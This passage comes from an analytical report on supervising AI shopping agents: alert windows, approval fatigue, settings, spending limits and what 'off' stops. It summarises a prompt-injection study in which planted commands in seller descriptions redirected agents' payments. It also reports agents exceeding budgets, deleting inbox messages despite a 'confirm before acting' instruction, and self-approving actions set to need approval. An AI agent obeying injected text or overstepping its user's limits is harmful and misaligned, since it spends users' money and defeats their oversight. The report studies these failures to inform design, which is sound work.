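The objection window has to cover the time until someone looks at the phone, the time they need to check the purchase, and any time they spend on other alerts first. Suppose someone in the household looks at a phone within 20 minutes during the day and needs five minutes to check each purchase. A 25-minute window is enough for one alert, but if four arrive together, the last one needs 40 minutes. At night, it may be eight hours before anyone looks at the phone.

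Prices that may expire are a reason not to wait, though less often than one might think. If the supermarket accepts changes until 10 p.m., the agent can wait until 6 p.m. to send the basket without losing anything. The streaming trial also has a known deadline, so the agent can choose an hour when the household usually answers. The flight is harder to time because nobody knows when the fare will rise.

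An agent could count only the hours when its user is normally awake toward the time allowed for objecting. The household would miss some overnight fares but would no longer lose its chance to object while asleep. The agent could also ask in the evening what to do if a cheap fare appears at 3 a.m. The household's answer would be a limit set in advance, with the same advantages and gaps as other such limits.

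Alerts that arrive together can also be about purchases that depend on each other. If the household stops the flight but misses the alert about the hotel, it is left with a hotel room but no flight. The agent should put both purchases in one alert with one deadline.

### One hundred purchases

An invented example shows how much it matters what happens when the user doesn't respond to an alert. An agent prepares 100 purchases, two of which are wrong. The user sees 60% of the alerts in time and always judges correctly.

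Under the objection model, the user stops 60% of wrong purchases, so an average of 0.8 of the two go through, along with all 98 good ones. Under the confirmation model, no wrong purchase goes through, because the user rejects those they see and the agent drops the rest. But the user also misses 40% of the alerts about good purchases, which holds up an average of 39.2 good purchases.

The confirmation model therefore delays 49 good purchases for every extra wrong one it prevents. This ratio stays the same however attentive the user is. If the user sees 90% of the alerts, for example, the objection model lets through 0.2 wrong purchases and the confirmation model delays 9.8 good ones. The ratio does depend on how often the agent is wrong, and would fall to four to one if 20 of the 100 purchases were wrong. This is a good reason to require approval while agents still choose badly and to relax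 the requirement as they improve.

It also gives the household a way to choose. Confirmation is better if a wrong purchase costs more than 49 times as much as a delay. For a non-refundable €385 ticket, confirmation is better if a delay costs less than about €7.86 on average. For €20 of unwanted food, the delay would have to cost less than 41 cents, and most people would pay more than that to have dinner arrive on time.

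### When an alert is worth sending

Under the objection model, an alert is worth sending when *p* × *L* × *r* is greater than *c*, where:

- *p* is the chance that the purchase is wrong
- *L* is the loss that the user could not recover afterwards
- *r* is the chance that the user responds correctly and in time
- *c* is the cost of interrupting the user.

The left side is the loss the alert is expected to prevent. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz developed earlier models of this type, which compare the expected benefit of a single decision by a computer assistant with its drawbacks.

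Suppose an interruption costs the household €1 in time and annoyance. If the flight booking has a 2% chance of error, €385 would be unrecoverable, and the household has a 60% chance of responding correctly, the alert prevents an expected loss of €4.62 and is worth sending. The weekly groceries may have a 10% chance of containing a mistake, but perhaps only €5 of fresh food would go to waste. At the same response rate, an alert prevents an expected loss of 30 cents, so the agent should buy the food and send a receipt.

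The chance of a correct response is easy to overestimate. If the flight alert arrives at 3 a.m. and the household has half an hour to respond, that chance may be 2%. The alert is worth about 15 cents in that case, and the household could still lose €385. The agent should instead wait for a yes before buying, because under the confirmation model the household also avoids the loss if nobody replies.

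The rule also treats each alert as if it were the only one. But each alert may make people pay less attention to later ones, which would lower *r* for every later purchase. Most of the evidence on this comes from programmers.

### What programmers do with approval requests

The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, it used to require the user's approval for each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users.

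Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, since users most often interrupted to add missing information or correct something. But an agent that runs longer between approvals gives people more opportunities to interrupt it, so the rise in interruptions does not prove that they were watching more closely.

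Users approve 97% of requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone proves little. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

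Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing approvals with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk. But the gap between success rates of 89% and 13.6% is too large for the artificial setting alone to explain. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

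These findings probably apply only partly to shopping. A date and a price are easier to understand than a command, and people may look harder when their own money is at stake. An agent that buys groceries weekly would take almost a year to make 50 requests, which leaves time for attention to recover. The interruption figures are the least relevant, because a programmer may be watching the screen while a shopper may not be looking at their phone. Stepping in after a mistake works better when the mistake can be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, but buying a non-refundable ticket is one of the purchases that can't be undone.

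The risk that approval becomes a habit is more likely to carry over to shopping. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping the check when in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore be a sign of fatigue. For a shopping agent that learns from its user's answers, 50 quick approvals of the weekly basket are poor evidence that the household wants it to stop asking.

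Users can describe paying less attention but may not notice it as it happens, according to *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which combines a study of 12 people's everyday AI use with a programming experiment on 36 people. A supplier therefore can't find out whether its alerts work by asking customers if they read them.

### How people judge everyday tasks

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a household's situation. In this experiment, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, including a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass.

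People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones. About a third approved the insurance, and about a third approved the lounge pass. They averaged 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. No real money was at stake, and some participants may have thought insurance was a sensible addition, which is also how real customers end up accepting unwanted extras.

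With Yan's result, we can drop the assumption that users always judge correctly. The table covers the same 100 purchases, two of them wrong, for a user who sees 60% of the alerts in time.

| How many wrong purchases the user recognises after seeing the alert | Wrong purchases that go through under the objection model | Wrong purchases that go through under the confirmation model |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.8 | 0 |
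| 60%, about as many as Yan's participants | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| 14%, about as many as Anthropic's testers | 1.83 | 1.03 |

In the last row, the confirmation model prevents nearly one of the two wrong purchases, mostly because the user misses the request and doesn't respond. The user's judgement prevents fewer than 0.2 wrong purchases. Much of the remaining protection is lost if the user finds the old request the next morning and taps yes without reading it.

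Involving people more in an agent's work does not reliably improve their judgement. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying off a credit card. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could only accept the results.

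Without help from users, the agent completed 54% of the tasks correctly. When users took part in both stages, it completed 56%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For a trip to Japan, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not fit the request, and letting users check each step raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. The agent booked the flight correctly 98% of the time without help, so users had little to fix. When the agent's plan was good, users' edits tended to make it worse.

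Participants who got involved were also no better at telling a correct result from a wrong one, and they found the work more demanding. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the plans too readily because they looked so reasonable. The experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those of late 2026, so its error rates are out of date. But plausible mistakes may well become a bigger problem with better models, since their remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot.

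### Agents that stop at a choice

An agent can also pause when the user has a real choice to make. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) built such an agent, Morae, for blind and low-vision people. If a user asks for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water, an ordinary agent may pick one of several equally cheap bottles without mentioning the others. Morae stops, describes the flavours and ratings, and lets the user decide.

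Ten blind or low-vision participants compared Morae with two other agents, including OpenAI's Operator. They made an average of 4.0 choices that matched their preferences with Morae and 3.0 with Operator, but each task took 129 seconds with Morae instead of 87. One advantage of asking users about flavours is that they can't answer by tapping yes out of habit.

Pausing at the right time is difficult, however. In a test on 256 tasks, about 40% of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong moment, and it missed about 30% of the pauses that users needed. A household could not assume that an agent had fully understood a request just because it hadn't asked a question.

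Checking an agent's work during a task can be faster than checking it once at the end. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *When Should Users Check?*. They placed the checks using a model that balances the time a check takes against the time needed to find an error later and repeat the work. In an experiment with 48 people, checks along the way made tasks 13.5% faster overall and shopping tasks 17.4% faster, and 81% of participants preferred them. The benefit came mainly from tasks with early errors, where the time fell by about 29%. When errors came late, the extra checks made the task slightly slower.

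For the flight, this suggests that the agent should ask about the dates and luggage before it searches, so that a mistake about either doesn't waste the search. The household would still need an alert at the end, because the agent can't know the price or the terms until it has found a ticket. Zhou and colleagues also found that people expected few checks on tasks they considered simple, such as filling a shopping cart, and were then frustrated when the agent made mistakes on those tasks.

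In both experiments, participants were already at a computer working with the agent. The results are therefore some evidence of how people judge a request, but not of whether they would notice one while busy with something else.

### Warnings before a bank charge

Better evidence on whether people notice alerts comes from UK banks. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates them, tested text messages that warned customers about overdraft charges. The trials covered more than a million customers of two large banks between November 2017 and April 2018. A customer who ignores such a warning pays the charge, much as a shopper who ignores an alert under the objection model pays for the purchase.

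*Time to act* (Adams, Grubb and colleagues, 2018) reports how alerts affected overdraft and failed-payment charges. In one trial, alerts warned customers who had spent more than their agreed limit, or whose payment was about to fail, and gave them a day to move money into the account. These alerts reduced the relevant charges by 13% to 18%, or about £0.39 to £0.46 per customer per month, an average that includes people who never paid any charges. Another alert, sent as soon as customers started using an agreed overdraft, reduced agreed overdraft charges by 3% to 8%.

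Earlier warnings, sent when a customer's balance was getting low, did not convincingly reduce charges. In *Sending out an SMS*, Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2024) later estimated that last-minute warnings about unagreed overdrafts and failed payments reduced charges by 17% to 19%. They found no statistically significant extra benefit from early warnings, but could not rule out a worthwhile one.

An alert about the streaming trial should therefore probably arrive a day before the first payment, when the household can still cancel and has a reason to do so immediately. If the reminder came two weeks earlier, the household could more easily put off cancelling. The studies did not test subscriptions, but the decision is similar because the household has to act before a known charge.

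The reduction in charges doesn't measure how many people noticed the message, because some customers read it but had no money to transfer, and others may have wanted to borrow. More people might act on a shopping alert, since cancelling an unwanted purchase takes one tap and requires no savings. But the bank customers in the most successful trial had a day to respond, far longer than an agent can safely wait before buying many cheap fares.

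The trials also show why alerts should be on from the start. By early 2015, only 3% to 8% of customers had signed themselves up for any overdraft alert. The banks enrolled people automatically. Adams and colleagues found little sign of "alert fatigue", and surveyed customers did not find the messages distracting or annoying.

### Whether more alerts mean more control

People can feel in control while exercising little control. All of Yan's participants reported high control, including a group that set its own rules in advance and stopped only about 40% of the unrequested actions. Some experiments suggest that extra alerts increase control, while others suggest that they reduce it. The effect depends on whether people pay less attention as alerts accumulate.

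Suppose again that two of 100 purchases are wrong. One agent sends an alert for all 100, and another sends alerts only for the ten that look riskiest, which include 70% of the wrong ones. If the user catches 60% of the wrong purchases they are alerted to, the first agent's alerts stop 1.2 wrong purchases and the second's stop 0.84, so more alerts are better. But Anthropic's test suggests that 100 alerts might wear the user down until they catch only 5%, while with ten alerts they might still catch 17%. In that case the first agent's alerts stop 0.1 wrong purchases and the second's stop 0.24, so fewer alerts are better.

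Attention fell steeply among Anthropic's testers, who saw dozens of requests in one sitting. Yan found no such effect over a shorter series. One group used an automated filter that cut the number of requests from 18 to 10. Those 10 included all seven unrequested actions, but the group still stopped only 53.9% of those actions. The bank customers showed little fatigue either. A household may therefore cope well with three or four alerts a week, but probably not with an agent that asks about every item in every basket.

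#### Ranking alerts by risk

An agent that asks about only some purchases needs a good way to choose them. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested a separate AI check that read the product information before a purchase and asked the user if that information did not settle the user's concern. For example, a shopper might have wide feet and the reviews of a shoe might disagree about its fit. Across 16 AI models under instructions that encouraged them to buy, the check asked 181 times, compared with 657 for a policy of always asking. It caught every purchase where the information was missing or contradictory.

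The researchers had removed or altered that information, so the gaps were probably easier to detect than those on a real shop's website. The check looked only at the product information, so it would let through a well-described but non-refundable ticket, which the *p* × *L* × *r* rule would flag.

Many people also want more alerts than a system that ranks by risk would send. Shimizu and colleagues asked 15 people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, to imagine being the shopper and decide how much the agent could do alone. Even when the product suited the shopper, was returnable, had a normal price and came with full information, participants withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers. They disagreed considerably about how much to allow, so one ranking is unlikely to suit everyone.

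#### Batching

An agent can also combine several small purchases in one message. A household might get one list at 7 p.m., with one deadline, instead of six alerts during the day about items such as milk, batteries and a toothbrush. This works only if every purchase can wait until the evening.

Users can miss a wrong item in a long batched alert. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small errors with serious effects when a detailed display listed each of the agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster. Zhou and colleagues also found that each check took 38% less time when people reviewed only the latest steps instead of the whole task. A batched alert should therefore begin with whatever is unusual, such as a new seller or a price well above last week's, and list regular items last. It should also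 let the user stop one item without cancelling the others.

#### Longer windows for purchases that can't be undone

A longer window gives people more time to notice an alert, which is most valuable when they can't get their money back. If waiting until the evening raises the chance of a correct response about the €385 ticket from 60% to 90%, the alert prevents an extra €2.31 of expected loss at a 2% error rate. The wait is worthwhile only if the expected fare increase is smaller than that, and on a popular route the fare may well rise by more.

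The benefit of waiting grows quickly if the agent makes more mistakes. At a 20% error rate, the same wait is worth €23.10, so it is worthwhile even if the fare rises considerably in the meantime. A fixed legal minimum, such as one hour for every irreversible purchase, would therefore be too short for an unreliable agent and too long for a reliable one. It would also not help a household that is asleep for the whole hour.

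Allowing more time to respond can't help when the seats may sell out within minutes. The supplier then has to decide what the agent does if nobody replies: buy, which risks a useless ticket, or wait, which risks missing the fare. Missing the fare usually costs only the difference between today's price and tomorrow's, so it is safer for the agent to wait for approval unless the household has said otherwise.

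## Whether settings are understood, used and obeyed

A household can decide in advance what its agent should do when nobody answers an alert. This is one of many settings, or parameters, and good settings make many alerts unnecessary. But settings help only if people choose them deliberately and the agent follows them.

### Four kinds of setting

- Hard limits rule purchases out. Examples are a €400 maximum, one grocery order a week and a list of permitted supermarkets. A purchase either meets them or doesn't, so ordinary software can check.
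- Preferences rank the purchases that remain. A household may care about price, departure time and luggage, and the weight of each preference determines how much it counts.
- The degree of independence determines when the agent may buy without asking.
- Data permissions determine what the agent may read, such as an inbox, a calendar or past orders.

A limit that is too low soon becomes obvious because the agent buys nothing. A badly chosen weight is harder to notice, since the agent still buys something reasonable. Data permissions involve a trade-off, because past orders help an agent pick the right milk but also help a company sell. De Conca (2023), in *The present looks nothing like the Jetsons*, points out that voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa build detailed profiles that serve both purposes.

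### How a weight changes the purchase

Suppose the agent finds two flights under the €400 ceiling and scores each from 0 to 100 for price and for convenience. If *w* is the weight on price, each flight's total is *w* × price score + (1 − *w*) × convenience score.

| Flight | Price score | Convenience score | Total when *w* = 0.5 | Total when *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €340, leaves at 5 a.m. | 90 | 40 | 65 | 75 |
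| €385, leaves at 10 a.m. | 60 | 80 | 70 | 66 |

The agent books the later flight with a weight of 0.5 and the earlier one with a weight of 0.7, with the ranking changing at about 0.57. A household that knows only its ceiling can't predict which ticket it will get.

A household that knows the weight on price still can't tell which flight the agent will pick unless it also knows how the agent calculates the scores. Suppose the price score is instead the percentage saved compared with the ceiling, which gives the earlier flight 15 points and the later one 3.75. The agent then picks the later flight even when the weight on price is 0.7, and picks the earlier one only above about 0.78. The household would therefore learn very little from a slider marked "price: 70%". It would be clearer to ask whether leaving at 10 a.m. instead of 5 a.m. is worth an extra €45.

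### What users should be able to see and change

Principle 7 of the European Law Institute's 2023 report would let users set and revise values such as the maximum price. Companies would have to disclose any pre-set parameters, and traders would also have to disclose whether and how their agents prioritize some criteria over others. In the Institute's view, users' control over their agents makes it fair to bind users to the agents' purchases, and that control includes knowing the relative weights of the criteria.

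The Institute describes an agent on a property platform that finds and rents apartments for many people at once. Most want the second floor or higher, and a few say they have no preference. If the agent does its best for each person, those few might get an apartment on any floor, but if it tries to satisfy as many people as possible, they get only first-floor apartments.

The people on the first floor would have trouble noticing this, because the agent has broken none of their instructions and each apartment may look like a fair result. They might have answered differently if they had known that "no preference" would put them last in line for the higher floors.

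The Institute suggests modelling the rule on Articles 27 and 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which cover recommender systems, the software that selects what people see. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters and why some matter more than others. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling.

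The case for such rules is stronger for a buying agent because the agent may buy whatever it ranks first, whereas a person can scroll past a poor recommendation. A useful equivalent of Article 38 would be an option to buy the cheapest product that meets the user's requirements, because the user could check the result against other offers.

The Institute's draft provision would let consumers choose the types of parameter and "set values for these parameters", but it is unclear whether a weight counts as a value. If it doesn't, the household could learn that its agent puts convenience first but not be able to change that.

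### When a company sets the priorities

Principle 8 concerns agents that also serve the company behind a platform or a product. The Institute prefers clear disclosure to a ban. The company would tell the user that the agent considers only the traders on its platform, or only those the manufacturer selected, and that other traders exist.

Alexa, an early example, first suggested an item labelled "Amazon's Choice" when a user asked it to buy something, according to De Conca. Amazon had complete discretion over which products got the label. The user heard only a spoken description of that one offer, which made it hard to compare with others.

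If commission affects how the agent ranks traders, the household needs to know. A notice about which traders the agent considers would not include how it ranks them, but Principle 7's duty to disclose priorities could cover the role of commission.

### Whether people change the defaults

There is little direct evidence on how shoppers use the settings of buying agents, and two findings from other fields differ on whether people change default settings. Few UK bank customers signed up for overdraft alerts before the banks enrolled people automatically. But programmers using Claude Code often switched away from the default of approving each action, especially once they were experienced.

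The difference may be that approval requests kept interrupting the programmers, which gave them a reason to look for the setting, while nothing reminds bank customers of alerts they don't receive. If shoppers behave the same way, many will turn off a protective default that annoys them and keep a costly one they don't notice, such as a preference for a particular seller. Programmers are also more used to changing software settings than most shoppers.

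The supplier's choice of defaults may therefore matter more than the number of settings it offers. *Consumer Agency and Control*, part of a standard for AI financial products from the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, makes the most protective privacy settings the default and has users opt in to each feature. It also requires users' explicit permission for an agent to act alone, and open-ended permissions expire unless renewed.

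When a permission expires, the agent can do less unless the user renews it. This is safer than a permission with no time limit, but it could leave the household without its weekly groceries. The supplier should send a reminder shortly before the permission ends.

### Whether people can express what they want

Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant shows how hard it is to decide in advance what an assistant may do. One group of 35 people set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money, which left only 26 rules that settled the matter in advance.

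Yan sees a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. The broad categories may also explain part of the result. The rule about money covered both an airport ride the user needed and a lounge pass nobody had requested. "Allow" would have let the assistant buy both, and "never" would have blocked both, so "ask" was a sensible answer.

Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision. Participants who had written their own rules then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% among those who had to approve every action. The true difference could be smaller, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no requests about it, which removed some of the most cautious answers. Perhaps people who have written their own rules feel protected and look less closely.

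#### Learning from examples

People may find it easier to judge examples than to write rules. Shimizu and colleagues had 15 people decide how far an agent could go in a series of clothing and hotel purchases. They then used some of each person's answers to predict the rest. With 30 to 40 answers, they correctly predicted whether a typical participant would allow an automatic purchase about 79% of the time. Predictions based on other people's answers were much less accurate.

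The researchers also tested whether a simpler setting would be enough. They wrote instructions at five levels of independence, from buying only if certain to "just buy the best match", and tried them on 16 AI models. Even the best combination of level and model for each person matched that person's decisions in 74% of clothing cases and 64% of hotel cases, compared with 81% and 80% for rules learned from the person's own answers.

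The improvement for clothing is less impressive than it looks because participants allowed automatic purchases in only about a quarter of those cases. An agent that never bought clothes without asking would already have agreed with them about 75% of the time. The learned rules were clearly useful for hotels, where participants allowed automatic purchases in about half of cases.

Answering 35 examples would take less than five minutes at eight seconds each, roughly the pace of Yan's participants. But the household might have to repeat this for each kind of purchase. When Shimizu and colleagues used one person's clothing answers to predict their hotel answers, or the reverse, they were right only 31% to 32% of the time, compared with 83% to 91% within a single category. This comparison tested only one person, a member of the research team, so other people's habits may carry over better.

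An agent that keeps learning from examples could also gradually give itself more freedom than its user intended. Consumer Reports would forbid a product from widening its own authority by inferring permission from a user's behaviour. A supplier could follow that rule by having the user approve a short list of what the agent has learned, with entries such as "ask first if the item can't be returned".

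### Whether agents keep to a budget

In 2025, the best AI models already followed simple shopping instructions well. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time. They told agents to stay within a budget, or to choose a certain colour or brand, and arranged the products so that only one was correct. They ran each test 50 times per product category, shuffling the products' positions. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no mistakes.

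Agents did worse when they had to haggle. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, negotiate with each other as buyers and sellers. They sampled 50 real products from a set of electronics, vehicles and homes. For each product, they gave the buyer one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's estimated wholesale cost. They told the buyer to get the lowest possible price and reject any deal above the budget.

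Some buyer agents exceeded the budgets in their instructions, and some paid more than the retail price they had seen at the start. The budget existed only in those instructions, so nothing else stopped a deal that went over it. Conversations lasted up to 30 rounds, which gave an agent more chances to lose track of a limit than it has when choosing from one page.

Buyers with large budgets also gave in sooner, although they had the same instruction to get the lowest price. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with smaller budgets got much larger discounts on the same products, partly because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only complete a deal at a discount. Still, a household that raises its ceiling from €400 to €500 to be safe may pay more for the same seat. It might do better to have its bank enforce the ceiling without telling the agent the amount, although the agent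 could then waste time on deals the bank will block.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones appear to keep to a stated spending limit almost always. In October 2026, Shimizu and colleagues reported that 16 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, bought a suitable product in only 0.4% of cases when it was priced 20% above the user's limit. Even models that had bought every time when the price was below the limit stopped buying when it was above.

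This test only partly repeats the negotiation experiment, because each model saw a single offer with the price and the limit clearly labelled. Long negotiations may still cause more errors. Below the limit, the models bought in 91% to 99% of cases unless their instructions urged caution, with no reliable decline as the price rose from 12% to 90% of the limit. Households that set a high limit therefore can't count on the agent to treat expensive purchases more carefully.

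### Whether agents follow preferences

Agents are less reliable when they have to weigh price against quality or find the best offer. In another of the mock-shop tests, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 9% of trials. When one product instead had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in about 15% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in about 29%. The agents had no instruction to put price or rating first, but a sensible shopper would still choose the cheaper of two identical products.

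#### Hidden weights

A language model does not normally calculate a score like the one in the flight example, but researchers can estimate from its choices how much weight it gives each product feature. Allouah and colleagues did this by randomly varying prices, ratings, review counts, labels and positions in 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories.

The weight given to ratings relative to price differed greatly between models. With GPT-4.1, a seller whose product's rating rose by 0.1 stars could charge 67% more without losing sales. With Claude Sonnet 4 the seller could charge about a third more, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash about a quarter more. GPT-4.1 would have been about equally likely to choose a €30 lamp with 4.5 stars or a €50 lamp with 4.6. Few users would choose that trade-off, and no setting showed it to them.

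The models also responded to things that users don't care about. Claude Sonnet 4 was five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A platform that awards such labels can therefore influence an agent it doesn't own. Principle 8 would not cover this, because the agent's supplier may have no conflict of interest.

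Instructions only partly corrected these habits. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference. Telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the label, but position still affected their choices. An update could also change an agent's behaviour without anyone changing the settings. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top.

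#### Looking for the best offer

To obey an instruction to find the lowest price, an agent must also search properly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. AI agents for up to 100 customers dealt with AI agents for up to 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the business that met all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

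GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses. When agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better.

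One likely reason is that agents tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. Taking the first offer doesn't hurt the customer when the offers are equal, but an agent that stops there can't know whether a better one is coming. The user sees only a completed purchase that meets the requirements.

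#### Newer models and softer wishes

The 2026 experiment by Shimizu and colleagues suggests that models still follow limits more reliably than preferences. The same 16 models that almost never exceeded a price limit bought a product described as a poor match for the user's taste in 89% of cases. By comparison, 29% of human participants' answers permitted an automatic purchase of such a product.

How often the models held back from purchases that can't be undone depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Under the most cautious instructions, they held back from 92% of final-sale clothing purchases and 81% of non-refundable hotel bookings, compared with 17% and 10% under the most permissive. A household that tells its agent to "just book the best flight" may unintentionally give up this protection.

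Written rules made the agents less likely to buy against a person's wishes. The researchers turned each participant's answers into a short list of personal rules and added it to the agent's instructions. Without these rules, the models bought in 39% to 87% of the cases where the person had wanted them to ask or refrain, compared with 11% to 48% with the rules. All 16 models improved, and GPT-5.5 fell from 51% to 17%. But the agents also missed more of the purchases that the person would have allowed, 36% instead of 15%. These results may somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers derived the rules from the same cases they used for the test.

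None of these experiments covers the models released in autumn 2026, which may follow preferences better. But agents often chose badly in Visa's shopping test that autumn, so the problem had not disappeared.

### Instructions or limits outside the model

A user can set a €400 limit by instructing the agent or by having a bank or wallet refuse larger payments. The second method can be useful even if agents rarely break a clear limit. If they did so in only 0.4% of cases, a supplier whose agents met a million tempting offers above their users' limits would still cause 4,000 unwanted purchases.

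A dishonest seller can also try to replace the user's instructions with its own. Bansal and colleagues tested this by placing false commands for AI agents in businesses' descriptions, a technique called prompt injection. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, this often redirected every payment to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, so the risk depends on the model. The maximum amount set on a payment token applies whichever model the agent uses.

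Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Her instruction was a request to the model, and no separate software enforced it.

Some products make it hard for users to tell whether a setting is a request to the agent or an enforced limit. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, and users could not prevent this without blocking the tool. ChatGPT asked for approval in its chat mode, but the study found no way to set permissions in agent mode, where ChatGPT controlled a remote browser. The tests did not cover shopping, and the companies may have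 changed their products since. An email draft is harmless, but approving a payment this way would defeat the purpose of the setting.

Research prototypes do better on enforcement. Of the 21 that Michael and Roesner reviewed, 12 enforced at least some rules through ordinary software or the user's own decision, rather than an AI model's judgment. But only six clearly let users change their permissions later, which Principle 7 would require.

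The main weakness of outside enforcement is that somebody has to translate the user's wish into something software can check, which is easy for a price but harder for a category. Yan built a system in which an AI model read the descriptions of an agent's tools and sorted the tools into categories that users could block. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. A rule such as "no new subscriptions" could fail in the same way if a seller's description doesn't make clear that charges will recur.

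When ordinary software can't check a user's wishes, having a second AI model check them is a reasonable compromise, because an agent told to complete a purchase is a poor judge of whether it should. In tests by Shimizu and colleagues, a separate check caught every purchase with missing or contradictory product information, while relying on the buying agent's own assessment caught only 60%.

### Many settings or a few

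Detailed settings can describe a household's wishes more accurately, but each one takes time and can be wrong. A household that set three limits each for groceries, travel, clothes and subscriptions would have 12 values to choose and keep up to date. Consumer Reports asks for separate controls for individual features but warns against complex settings that obscure the user's choice. Yan's four simple rules, however, were too broad for people to commit to.

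The experiments suggest that a price ceiling belongs on the first screen, because it is easy to state, current models nearly always obey it, and a bank can enforce it. There should also be an explicit setting for whether the agent may buy things that can't be returned, because otherwise the answer depends on how the user phrases a request. Participants in Shimizu and colleagues' study agreed with each other most about reversibility and least about price and taste, so a supplier could make asking before a non-refundable purchase the default for everyone and learn the rest from each user's answers.

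That default needs a minimum price, or the agent would also ask about fresh milk. The household might tell its agent to ask before buying any single item that costs more than €50 and can't be refunded. The household also needs a separate setting for anything that leads to further charges, such as the streaming trial.

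## Whether switching off the agent ends its purchases and subscriptions

A household can set its agent to ask before starting a subscription, but that setting doesn't affect existing subscriptions. Switching off the agent usually doesn't end them either, though users may expect it to. This is because "off" can mean five different things, each of which leaves something running.

### Five meanings of "off"

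| What the user does | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Halts the current task | The search or purchase in progress, if the trader has not yet accepted the order | Other errands, such as next week's groceries |
| Suspends the agent | New errands, until the user resumes them | The agent's access to accounts and cards, and all existing contracts |
| Revokes the agent's access and payment credentials | The agent's ability to log in, read messages and pay | Charges by traders that hold the card details themselves |
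| Ends the supply contract | The agent itself and any fee for it | Every contract the agent concluded for the user |
| Ends the purchase contracts | Future charges, sometimes after a notice period | The agent, which may sign up for the same thing again |

Stopping the agent can leave a task unfinished, for example with an outbound flight booked but no return, so the agent should report exactly what it has already bought.

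Suspension suits a household going on holiday that wants no groceries for three weeks. Suspending the agent should also cancel any pending alert. Otherwise, an agent built on the objection model might treat the household's silence as permission when it starts again. Suspension may not affect instructions the agent has already passed to someone else. If the agent set up an automatic purchase in a shop's own price tracker, the tracker can still buy the product while the agent is suspended.

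Revoking access takes several steps because the permissions are in several places. The household may have to disconnect the agent from its inbox and shop accounts, remove its card from the supplier's wallet and withdraw any mandates it has signed. A mandate that runs until December still looks valid after the household deletes the app, because its digital signature remains valid. The wallet or bank therefore has to record the withdrawal and refuse to pay.

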